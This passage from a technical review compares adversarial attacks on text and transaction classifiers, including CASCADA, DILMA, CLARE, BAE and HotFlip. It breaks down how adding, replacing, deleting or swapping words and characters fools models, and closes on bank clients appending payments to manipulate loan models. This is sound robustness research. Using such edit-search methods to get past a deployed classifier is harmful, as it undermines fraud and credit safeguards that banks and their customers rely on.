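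Gradient descent produces a series of encodings, and the decoder turns each into a candidate sequence. The attack computes the true WER of each candidate and, among those that change the predicted class, keeps the one closest to the original. If no candidate changes the class, it keeps the one with the lowest score for the original class. Errors in Deep Levenshtein can therefore misdirect the search, but they don't make the reported WER inaccurate.

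The paper calls the attack black-box because the gradients come from a substitute. The last step needs class labels for the candidates, and the algorithm as written gets them from $C$, the symbol for the classifier under attack. If the labels come from the target, each attack takes up to 100 queries, since the team generated 100 candidates per sequence.

CASCADA turned the headline "nokia plots enterprise move" into "nokia steers enterprise move" with a single Replace. It turned "jayasuriya hits back for sri lanka" into "snow hits over back for sri lanka" with one Replace and one Add. Other headlines came out much worse, such as "tunisian president ben ali reelected", which became "bayern hat toshiba got reelected".

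### The same success with more edits

The attack targeted a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each topic and adds up the weights. The classifier sorted headlines from AG News, a standard collection of news articles, into four equally common topics. The last column gives the 2020 form of the normalised accuracy drop (NAD), which combines success with the number of edits.

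| Edit set | Normalised WER | Accuracy drop | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.492 |
| Add only | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.382 |
| Replace only | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.366 |
| Swap only | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.333 |

Restricting the edit set lowered the attack's success by at most 0.03. The normalised WER rose by 28% to 33%, depending on the operation. Fursov and colleagues concluded that all types of attack perform comparably.

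The result is in the expected direction, since an attacker who can use every operation often needs fewer edits to reach a successful sequence. But the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the operations. The team gives no error intervals, and with 1,000 headlines, for example, sampling error alone would be about ±0.03.

The table also has no row for Delete. This is a serious gap because Delete is the only operation that removes evidence without replacing it, and it allows an attacker at most 128 versions of a seven-word headline. If success had stayed near 0.6 even with so few options, the case that edit sets hardly matter would have been much stronger.

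The table also has no row for bank transactions, although they were the paper's main reason for limiting the edit set. The paper's general comparison of attacks does include CASCADA on bank data. Against logistic regression, it lowered accuracy by 0.32 when predicting a client's gender and by 0.29 when predicting age, with a normalised WER of about 0.2 in both cases. That comparison doesn't pair an Add-only run with an unrestricted one, so it doesn't show how much the limit weakens an attack on bank records.

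### How much of the headline is left?

A normalised WER of 0.5 corresponds to different changes to the text under different operations. If an attacker adds $k$ tokens to a headline of $n$ tokens, the normalised WER is $k/(n+k)$. At a value of 0.51, $k \approx 1.04n$, so the attacker has added slightly more tokens than the headline originally had.

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) report in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* that AG News headlines average 6.61 tokens. For a headline of that length, the figures in the table correspond to about seven Adds or three Replaces. Swapping two different words adds up to 2 to the WER, so the figure for Swap corresponds to only about two Swaps. Attackers who count their own operations would therefore see large differences between rows with almost identical WER.

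A large drop in accuracy is not surprising when so much of the text was changed. In the 2021 paper, an LSTM classifier labeled about 86% of these headlines correctly. If the logistic regression started at a similar accuracy, a drop of 0.62 left it at about 24%. Replacing every headline with another one chosen at random would leave it at about 25%, because there are four equally common topics. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers differ, but it suggests that the attack lowered accuracy little more than random replacement would have.

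The paper's simplest attack supports this. It adds random noise to the encoding of the original, decodes the result, and repeats this until it has enough candidates. Against the same classifier, this random walk lowered accuracy by 0.66, more than CASCADA did, with a normalised WER of 0.70. A version that accepts or rejects each random step according to the WER and the predicted class lowered accuracy by 0.72, with a WER of 0.76. An attack that may rewrite most of a headline hardly needs gradients to change the predicted topic, though CASCADA's gradients did keep its WER lower.

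The paper doesn't measure whether a reader would still put the edited headline under its original topic. CASCADA turned "determined jones jumps into finals" into "ibm music jumps into match". The original is plainly about sport, but the new headline has no clear topic, so it is hard to count it as a mistake if the classifier no longer labels it sport.

The WER in the table also depends on CASCADA's search. HotFlip, the baseline, replaces words in the paper's examples and adds none. It lowered the same classifier's accuracy by 0.67 with a normalised WER of 0.22, while CASCADA limited to Replace produced a smaller drop with a WER of 0.50. Replacement alone could therefore produce successful adversarial headlines much closer to the originals, but CASCADA did not find them. A better search could lower the 0.50 and change the order of the rows.

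### The problem with Swap

The Swap row is hard to explain if the classifier used single words as its features. TF-IDF gives word $w$ in headline $d$ a weight such as

$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d) = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the headline, $N$ is the number of headlines in the training data, and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is how many of them contain the word. The logistic regression then computes a score for each topic $k$,

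$$s_k(d) = b_k + \sum_w \beta_{k,w}\,\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d),$$

and chooses the topic with the highest score. Word order appears nowhere in these formulas. "Nokia plots enterprise move" and "move plots enterprise nokia" get exactly the same scores, so an attacker who can only swap words should never succeed. The reported drop in accuracy was 0.61.

One possible explanation is that the features included pairs of neighbouring words. A Swap breaks up pairs such as "enterprise move" and creates new ones. Fursov and colleagues don't say whether they used pairs. Even if they did, classifiers of this type usually combine pairs with single words, and a Swap doesn't change which single words are present. A classifier that used only pairs would be unusual, but it would be more vulnerable, because a rearranged headline might contain no pair it had seen in training.

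The other explanation is that $m$ influenced the generator's edits but did not restrict them. Nothing in the attack enforces the edit set, because the function that CASCADA minimises does not contain $m$, and CASCADA chooses among candidates using only the predicted class and the WER. A decoder that received {Swap} could still replace a word, and the attack would accept the result. The BLEU score of 0.65 makes this likely, since the decoder often failed to reproduce unattacked headlines.

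The perplexity figures support the same conclusion. The team reports that log perplexity was almost the same for all the edit sets. That would be odd if one attack had only shuffled a headline's words while another had replaced half of them with plausible alternatives, because shuffling usually makes the word order less natural, which should raise perplexity.

The Add row is also in doubt because of the direction of training. The generator learns to restore the original sequence from a damaged one, so as described, training with {AddToken} would teach it to delete the added token. Replace and Swap don't have this problem because each is its own opposite. The code may reverse the roles of input and output when it trains with an edit set, but the paper doesn't mention this.

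Checking the edited headlines would answer most of these questions, but the paper reports no such check. An attack that only adds words keeps the original as a subsequence, one that only replaces words keeps the length, and one that only swaps words keeps the same words. Discarding every candidate that fails the relevant test would also make $m$ a binding limit, although the attack would then probably succeed less often.

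The team's code might also show whether the generator followed $m$, but the repository linked from the published paper may not cover this experiment. An entry in an index of software libraries, kandi's *dilma*, describes the repository as the code for the team's next attack. Its partial list of functions includes some for computing losses and distances, but none whose name refers to an edit set. For now, the safest reading is that CASCADA could still fool this classifier when the team requested particular edits, though it may not have kept to them, and that it changed more of the text to do so.

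### DILMA: no edit set at all

The team's next attack, DILMA, dropped the explicit edit set. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) introduced it, and the 2021 paper reworked it for text. DILMA replaces the encoder-decoder with a masked language model, partly because methods like CASCADA must compress each sentence into a single encoding, which loses detail.

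For each position in the input, the language model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. DILMA draws a new sequence from these probabilities, checks how well the sequence fools a substitute classifier, and adjusts the language model by gradient descent. It then draws again from the adjusted model. The team found that adjusting only the last layers worked better than adjusting the whole model. Each attack starts from the original language model, so the adjustments are specific to one input.

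Drawing a token at random would normally block the gradient, so DILMA uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, to pass it through this step. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(x', x, y) = \beta\,(1 - DL(x', x))^2 - \log(1 - C_y(x')),$$

where $C_y(x')$ is the substitute's probability for the true class $y$ and $\beta$ is a weight. $DL$ is again a Deep Levenshtein network, but here it works directly on the two sequences and estimates the number of edits between them. The first term is smallest when that number is 1, since a sequence with no edits is not an attack. The basic version of DILMA leaves this term out and only tries to fool the substitute.

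Fursov and colleagues tested the reworked attack on RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model from 2019. The substitute was an LSTM trained on half of the data. The four tasks were sorting news headlines by topic, recognising what a user wants from a dialogue system, and classifying two sets of film-review texts as positive or negative. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy after each attack. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, and SamplingFool draws sequences from the language model without adjusting it.

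| Attack | News | User requests | Reviews (SST-2) | Reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| HotFlip | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SamplingFool | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| DILMA | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| DILMA with distance term | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

DILMA lowered accuracy more than the other attacks on every task. Much of the drop came from the language model's ordinary rewriting. On SST-2, SamplingFool, which uses only that rewriting, lowered accuracy by 0.22, compared with 0.37 for basic DILMA.

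On news headlines, DILMA's drop of 0.13 is far below the 0.62 that CASCADA achieved in 2020, but the target had changed, so the difference doesn't show that DILMA is the weaker attack. HotFlip was used in both experiments, and its drop fell from 0.67 against logistic regression to 0.01 against RoBERTa. The two HotFlip runs may have had different settings, but a gap this large suggests that we can infer little from the 2020 results about how edit sets affect pre-trained models.

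DILMA also needed many edits for its limited success on headlines. Its NAD there was 0.023, under the formula that divides each success by its WER. With an accuracy drop of 0.13, this implies that successful attacks averaged more than five edits each, on headlines that averaged under seven tokens. The same calculation gives at least about two edits per successful attack on SST-2.

The team presents resistance to defences as DILMA's main advantage, but the evidence is mixed. They retrained RoBERTa on attacked texts and repeated the attacks. On SST-2, basic DILMA's NAD fell from 0.190 to 0.154, while PWWS's fell from 0.156 to 0.068. DILMA also kept a clear lead on user requests. But on news headlines its NAD fell to 0.003, below PWWS's 0.011, and on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews PWWS was ahead before and after retraining.

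A separate detector, trained to tell attacked texts from real ones, did no better than guessing against DILMA on user requests, only slightly better on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and much better on news headlines. HotFlip was harder to detect than DILMA on three of the four tasks, presumably because it changed the texts less.

Fursov and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label 200 attacked sentences from SST-2. The majority label matched the original about 70% of the time for each of the five attacks, including 72% for HotFlip and 70% for DILMA. Since HotFlip barely affected RoBERTa on this task, some of the disagreement probably comes from the sentences themselves, which are short and often ambiguous. But a few of DILMA's edits clearly reverse the meaning, such as the one that changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy".

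The training signal partly explains this. An attack can fool the classifier and stay within a few edits while still reversing the meaning of the text, and basic DILMA aims only to fool the classifier. In *XVD*, a later paper on attacks that train a generator, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues likewise argue that the classifier's gradients alone do not ensure that the attacked text is fluent or similar to real examples.

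With DILMA, the researcher loses control over the kind of edit. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on edits, but the distance term penalizes every operation equally, and there is no input for forbidding one. As an unintended effect of the design, DILMA can only Replace at the token level, because its language model produces exactly one token for each position in the input.

The printed examples show that this limit applies only loosely to words. "Flat, misguided comedy" has three words and its attacked version has five. Another review went from twelve words to eleven. The tokens may be pieces of words, in which case replacing the ending of "misguided" with "good" would add a word. A special token that disappears when the text is printed would have the effect of a Delete.

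This hardly matters for film reviews, but a bank client cannot replace a payment and so could not carry out the attack. Fursov and colleagues still tested the 2020 version of DILMA on bank transactions. In their 2021 study of banks, they returned to explicit limits and built attacks that add new payments.

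## On ordinary text, what does each operation add to an attack?

CASCADA generates a whole headline at once, so it may not have kept to the edit sets that the team requested. Most text attacks instead change one token at a time and can't delete words unless they include a deletion step, so their results for each operation are easier to interpret.

In these results, Replace and Add are about equally strong on their own, and an attack that can use both succeeds clearly more often than one limited to either. The effect of deleting words is harder to judge because no experiment tested it alone. All the classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, and none is larger than BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. The success rates may therefore not hold for newer or much larger models.

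### Replacing, adding and merging words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, presented CLARE, an attack that makes every edit by filling a blank with a masked language model. Besides Replace and Add (called Insert in the paper), CLARE has a Merge operation, which replaces two neighbouring words with a single blank, shortening the text by one word.

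One example is a news item about a "cybersecurity chief". A Replace can turn this into "security chief", an Add into "cybersecurity technology chief", and a Merge into "consultant" or "chief". If a Merge keeps one of the two original words, as with "chief", it is the same as a Delete. Otherwise it is a Delete plus a Replace.

A filler $z$ has to pass two tests. The language model must give it a probability above a threshold $k$, which keeps the text fluent, and the edited text $\tilde{x}_z$ must have a similarity to the original above a threshold $\ell$. Among the set $Z$ of fillers that pass, CLARE chooses the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct class $y$:

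$$z = \arg\min_{z' \in Z} \; p_f(y \mid \tilde{x}_{z'}).$$

CLARE does this for all three operations at every position and keeps only the best of the three at each. It then applies these edits one by one, starting with the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, until the predicted class changes or it reaches a limit on the number of edits. It scores each edit on the original text, so the order doesn't account for how the edits affect each other.

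Li and colleagues ran CLARE with one operation at a time. They used 1,000 AG News articles to attack a BERT classifier that sorted news articles by topic with 95.0% accuracy. In the table, the edit rate is the share of words changed, and a sentence encoder measures similarity. Both are averages over successful attacks only.

| Operations | Success | Edit rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 |
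| Add only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 |

Add and Replace are too close to rank, because with 1,000 articles each success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Using all three operations makes a much larger difference, raising the success rate 11 points above Add alone. The full attack also changed fewer words, even though its average includes articles on which the restricted attacks failed, which are presumably harder. Merge's low edit rate is weak evidence that it needs fewer edits, because the rate covers only the 47% of articles on which Merge succeeded.

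Merge has a low success rate partly because CLARE merges two words only if they form a noun phrase, a restriction that applies to no other operation. Li and colleagues found that it made the results more grammatical. An attacker who could merge or delete words anywhere would have many more options, so the 47.2% rate is weak evidence of how useful it is to shorten a text. Apart from this rule, the runs seem to have used the same thresholds and search, so the comparison is close to the fair test described earlier.

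The noun-phrase rule probably weakened the attack less than it would on other tasks, because nouns matter most for sorting news by topic. About 64% of CLARE's Replaces changed a noun, and around 48% of its Adds went into noun phrases, so the two operations tend to attack the same places. One plausible reason to combine them is that an extra word may fit in a phrase that has no good replacement.

Some of CLARE's added words changed the meaning of the text. In a test where a classifier had to decide whether one passage contradicted another, CLARE turned "nothing happened" into "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier changed its answer from neutral to contradiction. The topic of a news article is less sensitive to such changes. Crowd workers gave the official topic to 68% of the articles CLARE had edited, compared with 71% of the originals. This drop is much smaller than the one Dyrmishi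 and colleagues found for CLARE on reviews, where one word can reverse the reviewer's verdict.

### Adding a word or replacing one

BAE, another attack that fills blanks with a masked language model, allows a broader comparison because Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) tested it on seven data sets and three types of classifier: an LSTM, a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns of words) and BERT.

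BAE first removes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class depends on it. It then goes through the words from most to least important. At each word, it takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers, rejects those that change the text too much, and tries the others. If a filler changes the predicted class, the attack ends. Otherwise, BAE keeps the filler that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

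The attack has four versions. One replaces each important word, another adds a word to its left or right, a third does whichever works better, and the last does both. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, and the average similarity in brackets, for the four data sets with at least 500 test texts.

| Data set | No attack | Replace | Add | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 85.3% | 44.1% (0.87) | 32.1% (0.96) | 20.3% (0.94) | 19.2% (0.92) |
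| Opinions (MPQA) | 90.7% | 43.9% (0.76) | 33.5% (0.86) | 24.5% (0.83) | 24.3% (0.77) |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 97.0% | 77.2% (0.83) | 74.6% (0.92) | 64.0% (0.90) | 58.5% (0.88) |
| Question types (TREC) | 97.6% | 37.2% (0.82) | 32.2% (0.93) | 23.6% (0.91) | 20.2% (0.83) |

Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that Replace and Add often perform comparably, but Add lowered accuracy more in 15 of the 21 comparisons across their seven data sets and three classifiers. Replace lowered it more in five, and one was a tie. Those five all came from data sets with only 100 test texts, where a difference of a few points could easily be chance. On the four larger data sets, Add lowered accuracy more in 11 comparisons and tied in one.

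The rules favoured Add, so this doesn't prove that it is the stronger operation. An added word could go on either side of the important word, so BAE had up to 100 candidates for an Add and only 50 for a Replace. A replacement also had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The similarity threshold of 0.8 favoured Add too, since a text that keeps all its original words tends to score higher.

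Allowing either operation at each position helped in 20 of the 21 cases. BAE still changed each position at most once, so the number of edits stayed comparable. On film reviews, the choice lowered BERT's accuracy by 12 points more than Add alone. The "both" version can make twice as many edits, so it is not directly comparable, but its advantage over "either" was only 0.2 to 5.5 points on the sets in the table.

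The exception shows how a larger edit set can hurt an attacker with an imperfect search. Against the LSTM on question types, Add alone lowered accuracy to 18.0%, but an attack that could choose Add or Replace lowered it only to 20.4%. Garg and Ramakrishnan report that, on 1.6% of all questions, the combined attack succeeded where Add alone failed, so Add alone must have succeeded on another 4.0% where the combined attack failed. The combined attack could have made the same additions, but at some point it chose a replacement that looked better and led to a worse result.

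The same problem affects how Garg and Ramakrishnan measure the need for each operation. For BERT on film reviews, the "either" attack fooled the classifier on 24.3% of texts where Replace alone failed, and on 12.9% where Add alone failed. They describe these as texts that require Add and Replace, respectively. But the figures show only that BAE's stepwise search didn't find a successful attack using the other operation alone, and a more thorough search might have found one.

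Li and colleagues describe BAE as adding words only next to a word it has replaced, and they count this as a weakness compared with CLARE. Their description fits only the version of BAE that makes both edits. The Add-only version leaves every original word unchanged and is more relevant to an attacker such as a bank client, although it still has to insert words in the middle of the text.

### Why deletion is harder to use

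In CLARE and BAE, the attacker searches dozens of fillers for each Add or Replace and often finds at least one that suits the attack. With Delete, the attacker can choose only the position.

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) chooses its edits at random. At each step, it picks an operation, a position and, where needed, a word. It then decides, partly at random, whether to keep the edit, favouring edits that lower the classifier's confidence and preserve the meaning. Unlike BAE, it can later undo an edit that seemed good at the time. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

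When Ni and colleagues' attack picks Delete, it removes the word with probability $1/k$ and otherwise leaves the text alone, where $k$ is the number of top candidates it considers for the other operations. This makes a particular deletion about as likely as a particular replacement. If the attack deleted a word every time it picked Delete, it would propose the same few texts over and over.

They then varied how often the attack picked each operation, always giving Add and Delete equal probability. The target was a classifier trained on AG News, with 90% accuracy. They call it TextCNN but describe it as an LSTM.

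| Replace | Add and Delete, each | Success | Edit rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 69.1% | 16.3% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 40% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 30% | 94.1% | 15.1% | 0.78 |
| 60% | 20% | 93.1% | 10.3% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 10% | 91.1% | 12.3% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0% | 87.0% | 14.3% | 0.83 |

In every run, an attack counted as a success only if the similarity was above 0.5 and the edit rate was below 25%. The best mix of operations had a success rate 7 percentage points higher than Replace alone. Ni and colleagues recommend the 60% setting, which lowers the success rate by one point but makes far fewer edits.

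The first row seems to contradict CLARE and BAE, where Add did at least as well as Replace, because Add and Delete together did 18 points worse here than Replace alone. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the limits on similarity and edit rate, but the second random choice could also explain it. Suppose $k$ is 20. In the run without Replace, the attack picks Delete in half of its steps but deletes a word in only 2.5% of all steps. In 47.5% of steps, it proposes no change. If every run had the same number of steps, this one had only about half as many chances to find a good edit as the Replace-only run.

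The run without Replace was therefore mostly an Add attack with half the search effort. The attack rarely used Delete, so this run provides little evidence about its effect. The middle rows are stronger evidence that the extra operations help, because these runs also wasted steps and still beat Replace alone. But since the probabilities of Add and Delete always changed together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

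### A blank that the model ignores

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to choose deletions with gradients. Each token enters the classifier as a list of numbers called its embedding. Write $e(a)$ for the embedding of token $a$, and $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is, so the attacker wants to raise it. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by approximately

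$$(e(b) - e(a))^{\top} \nabla L.$$

This works for Replace, but Add has no old token and Delete has no new one. The team used a blank as the missing token. They fine-tuned the target model on texts with blanks inserted at random and the correct labels unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the blanks. To add a word, their attack inserts a blank and then replaces it. To delete one, it estimates the effect of replacing each word with a blank, then removes the word with the best score.

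The printed formula for deletion has the two embeddings in the wrong order. It would select the word whose removal lowers the loss most, which helps the classifier. As with the distance formula for CASCADA, the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the experiment, since random deletions did worse.

The attack picks one of the three operations at random at each step. Guo and colleagues compared the attack on IMDB film reviews with HotFlip, which mainly replaces tokens, and with versions that used cruder methods for adding and deleting. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 90.4%.

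| Attack | Accuracy after | Edit rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 8.2% | 2.7% | 0.84 |
| Add, Delete and Replace | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
| With cruder additions | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| With random deletions | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.80 |

The full attack also did better than HotFlip on the other three data sets, with fewer edits on each. However, the two attacks differ in more than their operations. For example, the new one used what the target model had learned about language to restrict its choice of words, and the team had to rebuild HotFlip to attack BERT. The team did not run the new attack with one operation removed, so the gain from adding and deleting is unknown.

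The last two rows show that an operation helps only if the attacker uses it well. With random deletions, the attack changed about four times as many tokens and lost most of its lead over HotFlip. It isn't clear whether that version also used the cruder additions. If it did, they would explain part of the loss.

The blank token also gives this attack an unusual threat model, because the attacker needs both white-box access and a model trained to recognise the blank. If the model in use wasn't trained that way, the attacker would have to fine-tune it first, and would then be attacking a different model.

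### From words to letters

Attackers can also add, replace and delete characters. Deleting a character is much easier to hide than deleting a word, because readers can usually work out a word with a missing letter but may not be able to reconstruct a missing word.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack designed for models that read text one character at a time. Its basic edit is a flip, which replaces one character with another. A long text has thousands of possible flips, and running the model on each would be slow. The attack instead estimates the effect of every flip from one run of the model and one gradient calculation.

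The estimate relies on how the model receives its input. Each character slot $j$ contains a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that is there and 0 for all the others. Changing the character from $a$ to $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$. Let $v$ be the list of these changes across the whole input, and let $J$ be the loss. A first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight line near the current input:

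$$J(x + v) - J(x) \approx \nabla J(x)^{\top} v.$$

Since $v$ has only two entries that aren't 0, almost everything in the product disappears. If $g_j(c)$ is the gradient for character $c$ in slot $j$, what remains is

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} \approx g_j(b) - g_j(a).$$

HotFlip looks for the slot and the new character that make this difference largest.

An added letter pushes the later letters in the word one place to the right, so it changes several slots at once. Suppose a word has the letters $w_1, \dots, w_n$, including at least one empty slot at the end. Adding $b$ at slot $j$ puts $b$ where $w_j$ was, $w_j$ where $w_{j+1}$ was, and so on. The estimate is the sum of these flips:

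$$\Delta_{\text{add}} \approx g_j(b) - g_j(w_j) + \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} \left[g_i(w_{i-1}) - g_i(w_i)\right].$$

Deleting the letter in slot $j$ moves the later ones to the left:

$$\Delta_{\text{delete}} \approx \sum_{i=j}^{n-1} \left[g_i(w_{i+1}) - g_i(w_i)\right].$$

For example, if the word "film" fills the first four of five slots and the last is empty, adding an "r" after the "f" gives "frilm" and takes four flips: "i" to "r", "l" to "i", "m" to "l", and the empty slot to "m". Deleting the "i" from "film" instead gives "flm" and takes three flips.

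A sum of four terms is likely to be larger in magnitude than a single term, even if none of the four flips is especially useful. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each estimate by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips. This is the length of $v$, because each flip adds one entry of $-1$ and one of $+1$. If the flips' effects are unrelated, the typical magnitude of the result no longer depends on $N$.

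The estimate is probably less reliable for additions and deletions than for flips, because a linear approximation is accurate only near the starting point, and an edit that changes four slots moves further from that point than an edit that changes one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-based news classifier with a budget of 10% of the characters. The attack chose a flip around 80% of the time and chose deletions twice as often as additions, so roughly 13% of its edits were deletions and 7% were additions. Deletion's share is high given how few options it offers. But these shares only measure how often the attack's estimate ranked each operation best, and the researchers did not test how well the attack worked with any of the operations removed.

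In a separate test, the team limited the attack to flips, and it still succeeded on 98% of texts against the unprotected model. Additions and deletions could therefore have raised the success rate by at most 2 points, though they might have reduced the number of edits. The team left out additions and deletions because they take up to $n$ times as long to generate.

### When every misspelling looks the same

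For a classifier that reads whole words, the choice between adding, deleting and replacing letters may not matter. The DeepWordBug attack, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), relied on this. Word-based models of the time had a fixed dictionary and converted every word outside it to the same "unknown" token. "Comnputer" (a letter added), "Compter" (one deleted) and "Computnr" (one replaced) therefore each had the same effect as replacing "Computer" with that token.

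DeepWordBug scores each word by its effect on the classifier's output and then misspells the highest-scoring words. Gao and colleagues compared four ways to misspell them on an LSTM that classified AG News articles: replacing a letter, deleting one, adding one, or swapping two neighbouring letters. With the same limit of 30 character edits, the first three gave similar results and swapping did worse. Each misspelled word had about the same effect on the classifier whichever operation produced it, but a swap counts as two edits, so the attack could misspell only half as many words.

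Thirty edits is a large budget for articles that average 41 words. The attack as described uses the whole budget, even if the class changes earlier. With letter replacements, it lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, but it could have misspelled about three-quarters of the words in an average article.

The choice of words mattered far more than the choice of operation. On a set of spam and ordinary emails averaging 190 words, misspelling randomly chosen words lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. Choosing words with the best scoring method lowered it to 25.8% on the same budget. Random deletions on IMDB reviews similarly wasted much of the attack's effort on poorly chosen positions.

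Because spaces are characters, a character edit can also change how text splits into words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that tries several misspellings of each important word, along with a similar word as a full replacement, and keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most. One of the misspellings adds a space inside the word. The next table shows how such edits change the tokens of a word-based model, assuming it doesn't know the misspelled words. The edit in the last row follows the same logic but isn't one of TextBugger's.

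| Character edit | Example | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | awful → awfu1 | 1 | one Replace |
| Delete a letter | awful → awul | 1 | one Replace |
| Swap two letters | awful → afwul | 2 | one Replace |
| Add a space | awful → aw ful | 1 | one Replace, one Add |
| Delete a space | awful film → awfulfilm | 1 | one Replace, one Delete |

An attacker who may delete spaces but not words can still shorten the sequence of words. Likewise, an attacker who may only add characters can remove a word token from the model's input by adding a letter to the word, even though all the original letters remain in the text. To limit what the model can receive, a threat model has to define edits in the units that the model takes as input.

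Not every model replaces a misspelled word with the unknown token. BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, so different misspellings usually give it different inputs. A character-based model also receives a different input for each misspelling. Gao and colleagues tested only letter replacement on their character-based model, so their comparison of operations doesn't apply to it.

Spell checkers are an obvious defence against misspellings, and Li and colleagues give this as a reason to attack with real words instead. But a defence that corrects each word separately relies on the spaces being in the right places. If it receives "aw" and "ful" as two words, it may correct each one without checking whether together they form "awful". An evaluation that allows only changes to letters inside words would miss this weakness.

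### Where the rankings agree

In these experiments, adding words made a text less fluent than replacing them. In CLARE's tests, Add gave a perplexity of 93.1, compared with 85.6 for Replace, and caused more than twice as many new grammatical errors. For the Fraud's Bargain Attack, perplexity fell from 231 with no replacements to 110 with only replacements. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's human evaluation of BAE, people found texts with both additions and replacements less natural than texts with only replacements.

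The same judges recognised the original sentiment slightly less often when BAE had added words as well as replacing some. Yet the sentence encoder gave these texts higher similarity scores. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as a sign that the encoder is a poor measure of meaning. It also means that a similarity threshold favours additions over replacements, because an added word leaves the original wording in place. A harmful addition may therefore pass a test that a harmless replacement fails.

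Constraints can matter more than the choice of operation. When Li and colleagues removed CLARE's requirement that the language model find a word plausible, success on news articles rose from 79.1% to 95.7%. That gain of about 17 points is larger than the 11 points CLARE gained from using all three operations instead of only Add. However, the text became much worse, with perplexity almost doubling and similarity falling from 0.76 to 0.61. Removing just the similarity requirement raised success by only 3 points.

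The search method also affects the success rate. BERT-Attack, like CLARE's Replace, swaps words for suggestions from a masked language model, but it chooses where to edit before looking at the possible fillers. It succeeded on 63.4% of the news articles, compared with 66.7% for CLARE limited to Replace. This 3-point difference is larger than the difference between CLARE's Replace and Add, so a better search for one of those operations could easily change their ranking.

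Combining Add and Replace has a more consistent advantage, which appears with CLARE, in nearly every BAE test and, less directly, with the Fraud's Bargain Attack. Deleting words has not shown a similarly consistent advantage. It may save edits when the attacker can identify the right word, but it probably also contributed to the texts that people found nonsensical in the 2025 BeamAttack study by Fazla and colleagues. Deleting letters is a practical alternative to replacing them, and usually has exactly the same effect against a word-based model with a fixed dictionary.

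An attacker who can only add words loses less power than the smaller set of allowed edits suggests. Adding words alone lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 85.3% to 32.1%. But these attackers could insert each word next to the one that mattered most to the classifier, while an attacker who can only append words can't change that part of the text.

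## Which edits can a bank client make, and are they enough to fool a model?

A bank client can attack only by appending transactions, because each new purchase goes at the end of the record. In the main study of such attacks, appending a few payments changed between about half and four-fifths of a model's answers when the attacker had no access to that model. But a second model could nearly always distinguish the altered records from real ones.

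### What a payment record contains

A transaction record lists a client's payments in order. Each entry has a merchant category code (MCC), an amount and a time, and sometimes a currency or location. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (*Designing an attack-defense game*, 2023) released data with about 1,000 merchant codes for a competition on attacking and defending bank models. They count the code and the amount among the most important indicators of a client's behaviour.

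Banks use these records to predict whether a client will fail to repay a loan or move to another bank, and to detect fraud. A client who expects to be refused a loan has an obvious reason to manipulate the loan model. A client might also want to look ready to leave in the hope of getting a better offer. Researchers often test models that predict a client's age group too, but few clients would have much reason to change that prediction.

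A client chooses the merchant code only indirectly, by choosing where to shop, and has even less control over some other data. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models, assumes that an attacker can influence the details of a transaction or loan application but cannot freely change credit-bureau records, the platform's own risk scores or the account's history.

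### The past is fixed, but the future is not

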